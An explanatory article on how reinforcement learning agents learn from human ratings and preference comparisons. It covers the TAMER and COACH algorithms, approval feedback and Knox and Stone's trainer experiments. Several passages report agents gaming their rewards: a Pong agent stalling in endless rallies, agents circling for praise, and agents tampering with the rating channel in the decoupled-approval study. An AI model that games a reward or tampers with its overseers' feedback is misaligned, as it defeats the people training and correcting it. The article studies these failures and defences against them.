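# Human feedback to reinforcement learning agents on long-term consequences and morality

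## How people train learning agents with feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens next and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. In the classic setting, an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for a board game, whose rules already determine who has won, but much harder for a household robot or a car in city traffic, where no formula covers everything that matters.

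People can train an agent by watching it and rating what it does, or by picking the better of two pieces of behaviour. The agent learns from these judgements. Developers of language models rely heavily on this approach.

Human feedback is harder to interpret than a reward formula written by an engineer. The formula only has to score the present moment, because the learning algorithm adds up the later rewards. A person who presses a "good" button may also be scoring only the present moment, or may be scoring everything likely to follow. The person may mean that the action works, or that it is a decent way to treat the people nearby. If the algorithm relies on the wrong interpretation, the agent can learn something its trainers did not intend.

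### Basic terms

Researchers usually formalise the setting as a Markov decision process, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a standard statement of it. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, chooses an action $a$, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores the action on the spot. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each available action. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$, and a continuous piece of one is a segment. The return of a trajectory with $H$ steps is the sum of its rewards,

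$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes. At 0.9 each step of delay takes a tenth off its weight. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A delivery robot might earn 10 for handing over a parcel and lose 1 for every step it takes. It can reach the door in two steps by pushing through a queue of people (Route A) or in four by going round them (Route B). With a discount factor of 1, Route A has a return of 10 − 2 = 8 and Route B a return of 10 − 4 = 6. The reward function doesn't include the queue, so a perfect learner takes Route A and shoves people aside every time. At a discount factor of 0.9, the returns fall to about 7.1 and 3.9, so Route A is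 still better. At 0, the robot counts only the −1 for the first step, which is the same on both routes, so it has no reason to prefer either.

Two further quantities measure what an action leads to. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. If the robot keeps to whichever route it has started, the first step of Route A has an action value of 8 and the first step of Route B an action value of 6. The advantage compares an action with the agent's own average. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as

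$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under its current policy. A robot that picks each route half the time can expect 7, which makes the advantages +1 and −1.

| The first step of | Route A (through the queue) | Route B (round the queue) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 2 | 4 |
| Reward | −1 | −1 |
| Action value | 8 | 6 |
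| Advantage, if the robot picks each route half the time | +1 | −1 |

The advantages depend on how often the robot takes each route. Once it takes Route A nine times in ten, its average rises to 7.8 and the advantages become +0.2 for Route A and −1.8 for the other route, though neither route has changed.

### Forms of feedback

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions. One dimension is the person's intent. In their example, the owner of a household robot can evaluate it (she did not like how it cleaned the furniture), instruct it (use a different cleaner), or describe a general rule (wood of this type always needs the special cleaner). Evaluative feedback rates behaviour without specifying a better alternative. It can cover a single action, a segment,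 a whole episode or everything the agent does. People may volunteer it or give it when the system asks. Metz and colleagues note that when people are free to comment and do not, a designer can interpret their silence as agreement.

The oldest relevant form of feedback is the live rating, in which a trainer watches the agent attempt the task and sends positive or negative signals. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Pilarski and others trained the controller of a prosthesis with button presses, which the algorithm used as rewards of +0.5 or −0.5, with silence counted as 0. The controller learned useful behaviour when the trainer was consistent and did worse when the trainer was not. Other algorithms treat such signals differently, TAMER as action values and COACH as advantages.

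People can also give feedback offline by rating recordings. In a user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated segments from a fixed collection, and the researchers trained five reward models from each person's ratings. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a seven-point scale. But they often gave different ratings to segments with nearly the same return under the task's own reward function. The researchers take this as a sign that people care about things the reward function leaves out. The differences could equally come from people rating the same thing inconsistently across clips, and ratings collected only once cannot separate the two explanations.

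The third form is the preference comparison, in which a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Comparisons are now the usual choice because, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, ratings from people are costly, slow and inconsistent. Asking which of two outputs is better removes some of the inconsistency, since nobody has to remember what a "7" meant an hour ago. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that watching two trajectories can take more time and thought than reacting to one action.

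### From comparisons to a reward model

Two groups, Akrour and others and Cheng and others, independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The turning point came in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. A modern agent may need thousands of hours of practice, which is more than people can score. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict how people would score new behaviour. The reward model learns from a modest number of human judgements, and the agent practises using its predictions as the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, now usually means training a policy against a reward model fitted to human judgements.

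The system runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to raise the reward predicted by the reward model. The system picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as clips one to two seconds long. For each pair, the person chooses the clip they prefer, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. The system also updates the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

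The link between answers and rewards is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It works like the ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other. If $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for one step, the predicted probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

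$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Training fits $\hat r$ to the recorded choices by minimising the cross-entropy between them and the predicted probabilities. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. They applied no discounting, which amounts to assuming that the rater does not care when in the clip something happens.

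If the robot's evaluators see both routes in full and care only about the return, the difference is 2, and the formula predicts that they choose Route A in about 88 per cent of comparisons. If the clips end after the first step, the sums are −1 and −1, and the formula predicts an even chance. If they end after two steps, the robot on Route A has delivered its parcel and the robot on Route B is still walking. The sums are then 8 and −2, so the formula predicts Route A almost every time. The formula counts only what happens inside the clip, so it describes people wrongly if they also weigh what will happen after the clip ends.

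A less obvious gap is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot rule out a constant added to the reward of every step, because the addition doesn't change which clip scores higher. Yet adding 2 per step raises Route A's total to 12 and Route B's to 14, so the robot should now take the longer route. This problem didn't affect the results of Christiano's group because they had removed episodes of variable length from their tasks for another reason (an episode that stops when a robot falls over reveals part of the task). A delivery robot would have the problem because its trips vary in length.

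On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned substantially in most of the seven Atari games tested, though in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Evaluators needed three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The study was influential, but it provides less evidence about human raters than its reputation suggests. Each result with real human feedback is a single run, and the researchers themselves did the rating for two of the robotics tasks and all the novel behaviours. Much of the remaining analysis uses simulated raters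 that always choose the segment with the higher true reward.

In Enduro, a racing game, the evaluators tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robotics agents slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually comes before high reward. If so, what the algorithm treated as immediate reward already reflected some of what was likely to happen later. The team also had to drop a penalty for large torques in the robots' joints, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. When the comparisons came only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless rallies.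 This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats the 2017 framework as the standard way to learn rewards from comparisons of trajectories. For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the same formula but replaces the sums with one score for each complete answer to a prompt, so the answer is in effect a single action. What the user later does with the answer affects the training signal only if the evaluator thought of it.

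### What the robot's trainer might mean

A person who rates the robot's first step towards the queue may be judging only that step or also what she expects to follow. If she judges only the step, both first steps deserve the same rating. If she considers the whole delivery and cares only about speed, the first step on Route A deserves a higher one. A learner that mistakes one kind of rating for the other may count future consequences twice or leave them out. Her forecast may also be wrong, for example if she cannot see the queue from where she stands. Foresight feedback is a judgement she gives before she knows the outcome, so it is only as reliable as her prediction. Hindsight feedback is a judgement she gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

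An evaluator may also be judging whether a route is acceptable rather than how effective it is. Effectiveness feedback concerns how well an action serves the task, while acceptability feedback concerns whether the action is permissible, however well it serves the task. Suppose evaluators choose Route B in 70 per cent of comparisons because Route A means shoving people. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward difference of about 0.85 in favour of Route B. The same number could reflect a preference for a fast route or for a slow, considerate one, and a robot trained on it might take the long way round even when the corridor is empty. Evaluators can be asked for either kind of judgement. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving cars, annotators pick the trajectory that was more ethically appropriate, and the same formula converts their choices into a reward.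 Experiments would be needed to show whether people can keep the two judgements separate when asked for both.

If asked again, she might press a different button, and someone else might disagree with her. If half the choices go to each route, the formula sets the difference in reward between them at zero, whether everyone is indifferent, two camps hold firm and opposite views, or each person wavers from day to day. Inter-rater agreement measures how often different people give the same judgement on the same item, and test-retest reliability measures how often one person repeats her own. Christiano's 10 per cent allowance covers careless slips, but not a lasting disagreement about whether a robot may push through a queue.

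No one kind of evidence settles all of this. Theory can show what an agent would learn if ratings meant reward, action value or advantage, but not which of these people have in mind. Experiments with live trainers record ratings as people give them, but the agent keeps changing, so it is hard to tell what influenced any particular rating. With recorded behaviour, every participant can judge the same clips, and the researcher can calculate these quantities for each clip and check which one predicts the participants' choices. However, the task is artificial and often very small.

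Training experiments show whether a difference in feedback, such as foresight versus hindsight, changes what the agent ends up doing. Many use simulated raters, and these experiments can only show what follows from the assumptions built into the raters. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that most methods assume people are noisy but unbiased. The simulated raters in the B-Pref benchmark make mistakes and give extra weight to what they saw last, but even they are not based on human data.

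Experiments that ask people to rate effectiveness and acceptability separately can show that people are able to give two different answers, but not what the same people take into account when asked for a single rating. Studies of moral judgement offer the best measurements of whether people give the same answer when asked again, but they mostly use written dilemmas and don't involve a learning agent. Deployed systems have real users and real consequences but seldom a control group, so when a chatbot trained on approval misbehaves, it is difficult to tell how much of the misbehaviour the ratings caused.

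## What a rating can mean in theory

Suppose the trainer watches the delivery robot take its first step towards the queue and enters a number. A learning algorithm can use the number in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the future the trainer must predict and how much the robot must predict.

### Four readings of one rating

The table gives her ratings for the first step of each route, assuming that she cares only about speed and that the robot picks each route half the time.

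| The rating is | Route A (through the queue) | Route B (round the queue) | She must foresee | The robot must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | −1 | Nothing beyond the step | Everything the step leads to |
| Action value | 8 | 6 | The rest of the delivery | Which action has the highest rating |
| Advantage | +1 | −1 | The rest of the delivery, and what the robot would usually have done | How far to change its habits |
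| Approval | Any number | Any lower number | Enough to rank the actions | Which action ranks highest |

Immediate rewards are the easiest ratings to give, but they are also the hardest to learn from, because the robot has to discover by trial and error which first steps lead to the +10 at the door. Someone also has to choose a discount factor for it. If the trainer gives action values instead, she forecasts the later rewards herself, so the robot can be a myopic learner. But her forecast depends on how she expects the robot to behave afterwards. If it often gets stuck halfway through the queue, the first step on Route A is worth little under its current policy and 8 under a competent one. Advantages are even harder for her to give, because she also has to compare the action with what the robot usually does.

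A learner that misinterprets ratings can fail badly. If the trainer gives immediate rewards and the robot takes them for action values, it cannot tell the routes apart. The opposite mistake is worse. If the trainer enters the action value at every step and the robot adds these up as rewards, Route A earns 8 + 9 = 17, while Route B earns 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30. The robot learns to take the longer route because its ratings add up to more, and walking in circles would earn even more. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that earlier research found agents trained on human feedback as reward often fell into such loops.

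### TAMER

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, leaves all the forecasting to the trainer. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive person can consider an action's long-term effects and rate it within a short time. Reinforcement learning normally has to work out which of many past actions earned a late reward, and they say that this problem disappears. The agent only has to learn a function $H(s,a)$, the rating that the trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$. It repeats three steps:

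1. It adds up the ratings that have arrived since its last action. Call the total $f$.
2. If $f$ is not zero, it compares $f$ with its prediction for that action, $\hat H(s,a)$, and adjusts the prediction to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state, predicts a rating for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the simplest version, the prediction is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, $\hat H(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and the adjustment in step 2 is

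$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\bigl(f-\hat H(s,a)\bigr)\,\phi(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The agent never adds up future ratings. Only the order of its predictions matters, so a model that ranks the actions as the trainer does will choose as she would, even if its numbers are wrong. TAMER can therefore learn from approval as well as from action values.

Fast tasks also require a correction for people's reaction time. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a rating referred to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and they divided the credit by how much of each step fell in that window. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets a quarter, and the two steps before that get three-eighths each.

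Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, more than other methods that update after every move. Methods that search over whole policies eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. One would expect TAMER's early performance if trainers consider a move's later consequences when they rate it. But Tetris is an easy test of this, because a badly placed piece usually looks bad immediately.

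Knox and Stone also suspected that $H$ changes over time, because a trainer may expect more from an agent as it improves. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could adapt to gradual changes.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) after finding that people rated the same step differently depending on how the agent had behaved before. COACH treats each rating as an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected an action turned out. An actor-critic algorithm normally has one component that chooses actions (the actor) and another that makes this estimate (the critic), but in COACH the trainer takes the critic's place.

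The agent chooses an action $a$ at random according to its policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy. The trainer gives a rating $f$. The agent then calculates the gradient of the log-probability of the action, which is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make that action more likely, and moves by an amount proportional to the rating:

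$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

A positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Silence counts as zero and changes nothing.

Suppose a single number $\theta$ sets the robot's chance of taking Route A, which is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The number starts at 0, which makes the two routes equally likely, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. If the robot takes Route A, the gradient is +0.5, and a rating of +1 raises $\theta$ to 0.2. If it takes Route B, the gradient is −0.5, and a rating of −1 also raises $\theta$ to 0.2. Either way, the chance of Route A rises to about 55 per cent.

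With action values instead, the robot would raise $\theta$ by 1.6 after taking Route A (rated 8) and lower it by 1.2 after taking Route B (rated 6). The average change is still +0.2, but the chance of Route A rises to 83 per cent or falls to 23 per cent after a single rating. The average stays the same because subtracting the same amount from the rating of every action in a state does not change the expected update. MacGlashan and colleagues use this result from policy gradient theory to argue that COACH converges to a local optimum whether people give action values or advantages. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better.

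To give exact advantages, a trainer would need direct access to the agent's policy, but in practice she estimates it from what she has seen the agent do. COACH therefore depends on the trainer to predict what an action leads to and to judge accurately how the agent tends to act.

### Ratings that go out of date

Suppose the robot begins by standing still, which is worth 0, and the trainer rates every action by its advantage.

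| What the robot usually does | Return it can expect | What it tries | Action value | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | Route B | 6 | +6 |
| Always takes Route B | 6 | Route B | 6 | 0 |
| Always takes Route B | 6 | Route A | 8 | +2 |

A learner that stores these ratings as fixed values has 6 for Route B and 2 for Route A, so it goes back to Route B, although Route A has the higher return. COACH responds to the +2 by making Route A more likely. Once the robot always takes Route A, the advantage of Route B is −2, so the trainer criticises a step she praised at the start.

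TAMER is especially prone to this mistake because it ignores ratings of zero. Knox and Stone reasonably chose this rule because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention. But here the zero is the only sign that the stored 6 is out of date. A TAMER agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction would probably not even try Route A. The trainer could correct this by criticising Route B, which would lower the prediction for that route.

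MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay near the ball with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single small reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying, so it treated the small one as a correction and lowered its prediction below the one for driving. Under COACH, any positive rating strengthens the behaviour. The researchers designed the case to expose the problem, so it does not show how often TAMER fails with ordinary trainers.

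If the trainer gives steady action values, 8 for Route A and 6 for Route B, both algorithms can learn the right route. TAMER then has an advantage because its model can keep guiding the robot after she leaves.

Practical versions of COACH also don't follow the theory exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to neural networks that control a character in Minecraft. Trainers could enter only −1, 0 or +1, so a rating gave the direction of an update but not its proper size. The agent also stores past ratings and learns from them repeatedly. The algorithm corrects for changes in the probability of each action since the rating, but it cannot revise the rating itself, which the trainer gave with an older policy in mind. In theory the correction would work on average if the agent chose its actions at random, but this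 agent always takes the most probable action because trainers found a randomly varying agent too hard to judge.

### E-COACH

A designer may not know in advance which kind of rating a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for an algorithm that could handle three kinds. The rating is the immediate reward under reward feedback and the advantage under advantage feedback. Under policy feedback, the trainer has a target policy in mind and enters 1 if the action matches it and 0 otherwise.

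In the original version of COACH, a rating can affect more than the last action. The algorithm keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of the gradients of past actions that fades at every step, and multiplies the rating by the whole trace. However, it does not use the discount factor. Shah and colleagues argue that, under reward feedback, it therefore acts as if the discount factor were 1. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for a reward of 10 followed by nothing. Going left is better if $4+10\gamma>10$, which means a discount factor above 0.6. At a lower discount factor the agent should go right, but COACH would still favour going left.

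They say that COACH also settles on a poor policy under policy feedback, for the same reason. This is less convincing, because in a task that never ends, an agent that always matches the target earns the highest possible rating at every step, so the same policy is best at any discount factor. For advantage feedback, they accept the original argument that COACH converges.

Their variant, E-COACH (Episodic COACH), resets the trace $e$ to zero at the start of each episode and then, at step $t$, makes two updates:

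$$e\leftarrow e+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\gamma^{t}f\,e.$$

The trace no longer fades, and the factor $\gamma^t$ reduces the weight of ratings that come later in the episode. By the end of the episode, each action has been credited with the discounted sum of its own rating and all later ones. When the feedback is reward, this sum estimates the action value, so E-COACH makes the same expected update as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that updates at the end of an episode and reinforces each action according to the return that followed.

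Each advantage already includes an action's future consequences, but adding up advantages does not count those consequences twice. The proof uses the fact that advantages are deviations from the agent's own average, so the later ones cancel out in expectation. For example, if a robot later chooses between routes rated +1 and −1 with equal probability, that choice adds 0 on average to the sum for an earlier action, leaving only the earlier action's own advantage.

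Policy feedback needs a different argument. If every policy that earns the most from the ratings is also best for the task, then an agent that comes close to such a policy will do nearly as well as possible in the task. Shah and colleagues show that the target policy earns the most because it receives a rating of 1 at every step forever.

That last step does not carry over to tasks that end. Suppose the trainer's target is Route A, but once the robot has started on Route B, she approves of it continuing. Route A earns ratings of 1 and 1, and then the delivery ends. Route B earns 0, 1, 1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sums are 1.9 and about 2.4, so E-COACH would push the robot towards the wrong route. If she instead entered 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, Route A would have the higher sum. The two scales differ only by a constant, but the constant matters here, as it does for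 rewards learned from comparisons.

Action values are not among the three kinds of feedback, and E-COACH would mishandle them too. Each action value already includes expected future rewards, and E-COACH would add the values up over time, counting those rewards more than once. A designer who uses E-COACH therefore needs to know less about the trainer, but still has to rule out some kinds of rating.

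Convergence is also a weak guarantee, since it means only that learning settles at a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may still be poor. The result for policy feedback assumes that the agent gets close to an optimal policy, which convergence alone does not ensure. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid, Shah and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes. E-COACH learned well from all three kinds of feedback, as did Q-learning, a standard method designed to estimate action values from immediate rewards. TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. The simulated trainers followed the definitions exactly, but Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically give one-step rewards.

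### Approval feedback

Action values and advantages are precise quantities, and few people could put a number on either. Approval asks for less. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define it as a function $\delta(s,a)$ that respects the person's preferences between actions. If she would rather the agent took $a_1$ than $a_2$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s,a_1)>\delta(s,a_2)$. An approval-optimal policy is one that has the highest expected approval in every state:

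$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[\delta(s,a)\bigr]\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The formula contains no future approval and no discount factor. The person's ranking has to account for the future, and the agent only has to follow the ranking. MONA, a later training method, also combines far-sighted approval with a short-sighted learner.

An approval-optimal policy has the highest return only if the trainer knows the environment well enough to rank actions by their true long-term value, which Uesato and colleagues explicitly assume. If the trainer overlooks a shortcut and ranks it last, the agent will avoid it even after taking it by chance and arriving early. The benefit is that the agent has no reason to pursue a long plan whose individual steps the trainer would reject.

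The size of approval scores does not affect which policy is best, but it can affect learning. A neural network with limited capacity will make some mistakes, and training will do most to prevent them where the differences in approval are large. A person can therefore help the agent make its mistakes where they matter least by giving nearly equal scores to the options in a trivial choice and widely different scores to those in an important one. Ideally, the scores would also reflect what the agent is likely to do next, which would require the trainer to keep track of a changing policy, as in COACH.

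### Decoupled approval

An agent can earn high approval by interfering with the ratings. Suppose the trainer enters ratings on a tablet, and the robot can bump it so that 10 is added to whatever she enters. She rates going round the queue 2 and bumping the tablet −1, because she sees the bump as merely a waste of time. An ordinary approval learner gets the rating for an action after taking it. It therefore records 2 for going round and −1 + 10 = 9 for the bump, and learns to bump the tablet.

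Decoupled approval changes which action the robot asks about. In each state, the robot independently draws two actions from its policy, an action $a$ to carry out and a query $k$ to ask about. After performing $a$, it asks how much the trainer would approve of $k$ in the state it has just left, and uses the answer to change only the probability of $k$.

If the robot picks each action half the time, the tablet adds 10 to half of the answers, whichever action the question is about. The average answer is 2 + 5 = 7 for going round and −1 + 5 = 4 for bumping. Going round is ahead by 3, as in her true ratings. The bump still inflates the scores, but now by the same amount for both actions.

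The general proof is short. Let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that tampering adds in the state $s'$ that the agent reaches after its action. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\bigr].$$

The last term splits into two factors because the query is independent of the action that led to $s'$. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1, so any increase in some is offset by decreases in others. This leaves the update that the agent would have made with honest ratings.

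Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
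| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the fall in tampering came from using approval with a myopic learner, before decoupling was added. Those agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples but did not seek the blocks out. Decoupling with a policy gradient then lowered the rate to that of an agent that could not alter its rewards, which moved the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes even though it gained nothing by doing so. The results are averages of only two training runs. More importantly, the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, rather than from a person. The experiment therefore tests the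 incentive to tamper but leaves open whether people can give approval of that quality.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions could specifically raise the ratings given to questions about those actions. Suppose the bump adds 10 only when the question is about bumping. If the robot bumps the tablet half the time, the average answer about bumping is −1 + 5 = 4, against 2 for going round, so the robot learns to bump it more often. If it bumps the tablet one time in ten, the average is 0 and it learns to bump it less often. The two options get equal ratings when the robot bumps the tablet 30 per cent of the time, which fits the researchers' suggestion that decoupling may still work as long as such actions are rare.

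Decoupling also makes the trainer's job harder, because she often has to judge an action the robot did not take and so never sees what it would have led to. In those cases, her approval is foresight feedback. The method protects that feedback from tampering but does not improve her predictions.

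## Experiments with people who train an agent as it acts

Most trainers have never heard of action values or advantages, so researchers cannot ask them which one their feedback represents. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who designed TAMER, had people train agents that looked different distances ahead and checked which agents learned. Mark Ho, Michael Littman and others mostly scripted the agent's behaviour so that every participant saw the same actions, then compared the ratings.

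### More praise than criticism

Knox and Stone pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that earlier work had mostly discounted future rewards more heavily when the rewards came from people. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function, but for human rewards researchers had mostly chosen lower values, such as 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER in effect uses 0. The prosthesis controller that people trained with button presses had a discount factor of 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its weight.

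Knox and Stone suspected that low discount factors worked better because people praise freely. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative ratings in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone also checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car. Of these trainers, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game, but their trainers gave them more praise than criticism.

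This does no harm to a TAMER agent, but an agent that adds ratings up over time can get stuck.

### Positive circuits

A positive circuit is a sequence of actions that brings the agent back to where it began and earns a positive total on the way. Suppose an agent stands two steps from its goal, where the task ends. Its trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. If the agent walks straight to the goal, its return is $1+\gamma$. If it steps forward and back forever, its return is

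$$1-0.5\gamma+\gamma^2-0.5\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{1-0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| Discount factor | Finishing | Circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 2 | No limit |

Circling becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.82. The trainer could offer a larger reward at the goal, but at 0.99 the reward for the last step would have to exceed 24.6, and at 1 no reward would be large enough. Harsher criticism works better. If she gives −1 for each step back, circling at 0.99 is worth only about 0.5. But she would have to do this for every loop the agent could find, including loops she has not thought of.

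Knox and Stone first tested the idea with reward models learned from the recorded ratings of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. New agents learned from each model at various discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, using up the 400 steps of each attempt without reaching the hilltop. With 0.99, 18 did this badly. Yet every agent collected more predicted praise per attempt with a discount factor of 1 than with 0. The researchers watched five of the failing agents, and each repeated roughly the same circuit. However, the trainers had been rating a myopic agent and might have rated a far-sighted one differently.

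The second experiment dealt with this by having people train the far-sighted agents themselves. Knox and Stone recruited trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible. The board had 30 cells, the shortest route took 19 steps, and the robot took a step about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1, and pressing a key more often made the rating stronger. A session ended when the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, each training a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1.

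Robots that gave more weight to future reward did worse. Knox and Stone plotted the success rates without listing them, but their significance tests imply that 10 of 10 robots reached the water five times at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between 0 and 1 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006).

The failures also had the pattern one would expect from positive circuits. At each discount factor, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than every robot that did. Of the 42 reward models that the robots had learned by the end, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. (Knox and Stone's later papers also give 66.7 and 86.6 per cent for this share, but 35 of 42 is 83.3 per cent.)

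Most trainers adapted to discount factors of 0.99 and 1 by giving more criticism than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot seemed to respond only to the punishment key. Even so, half of the people who mostly criticised their robot left at least one positive circuit. A designer could remove these circuits by making every rating negative, but the robot would then have an incentive to end the task in any way it could, including by failing.

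### A goal that leads back to the start

The goal is unattractive in these tasks because the praise stops once the agent reaches it. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), changed the task so that the robot went back to the start after reaching the water and kept receiving ratings. This made it a continuing task, which has no end, rather than an episodic one.

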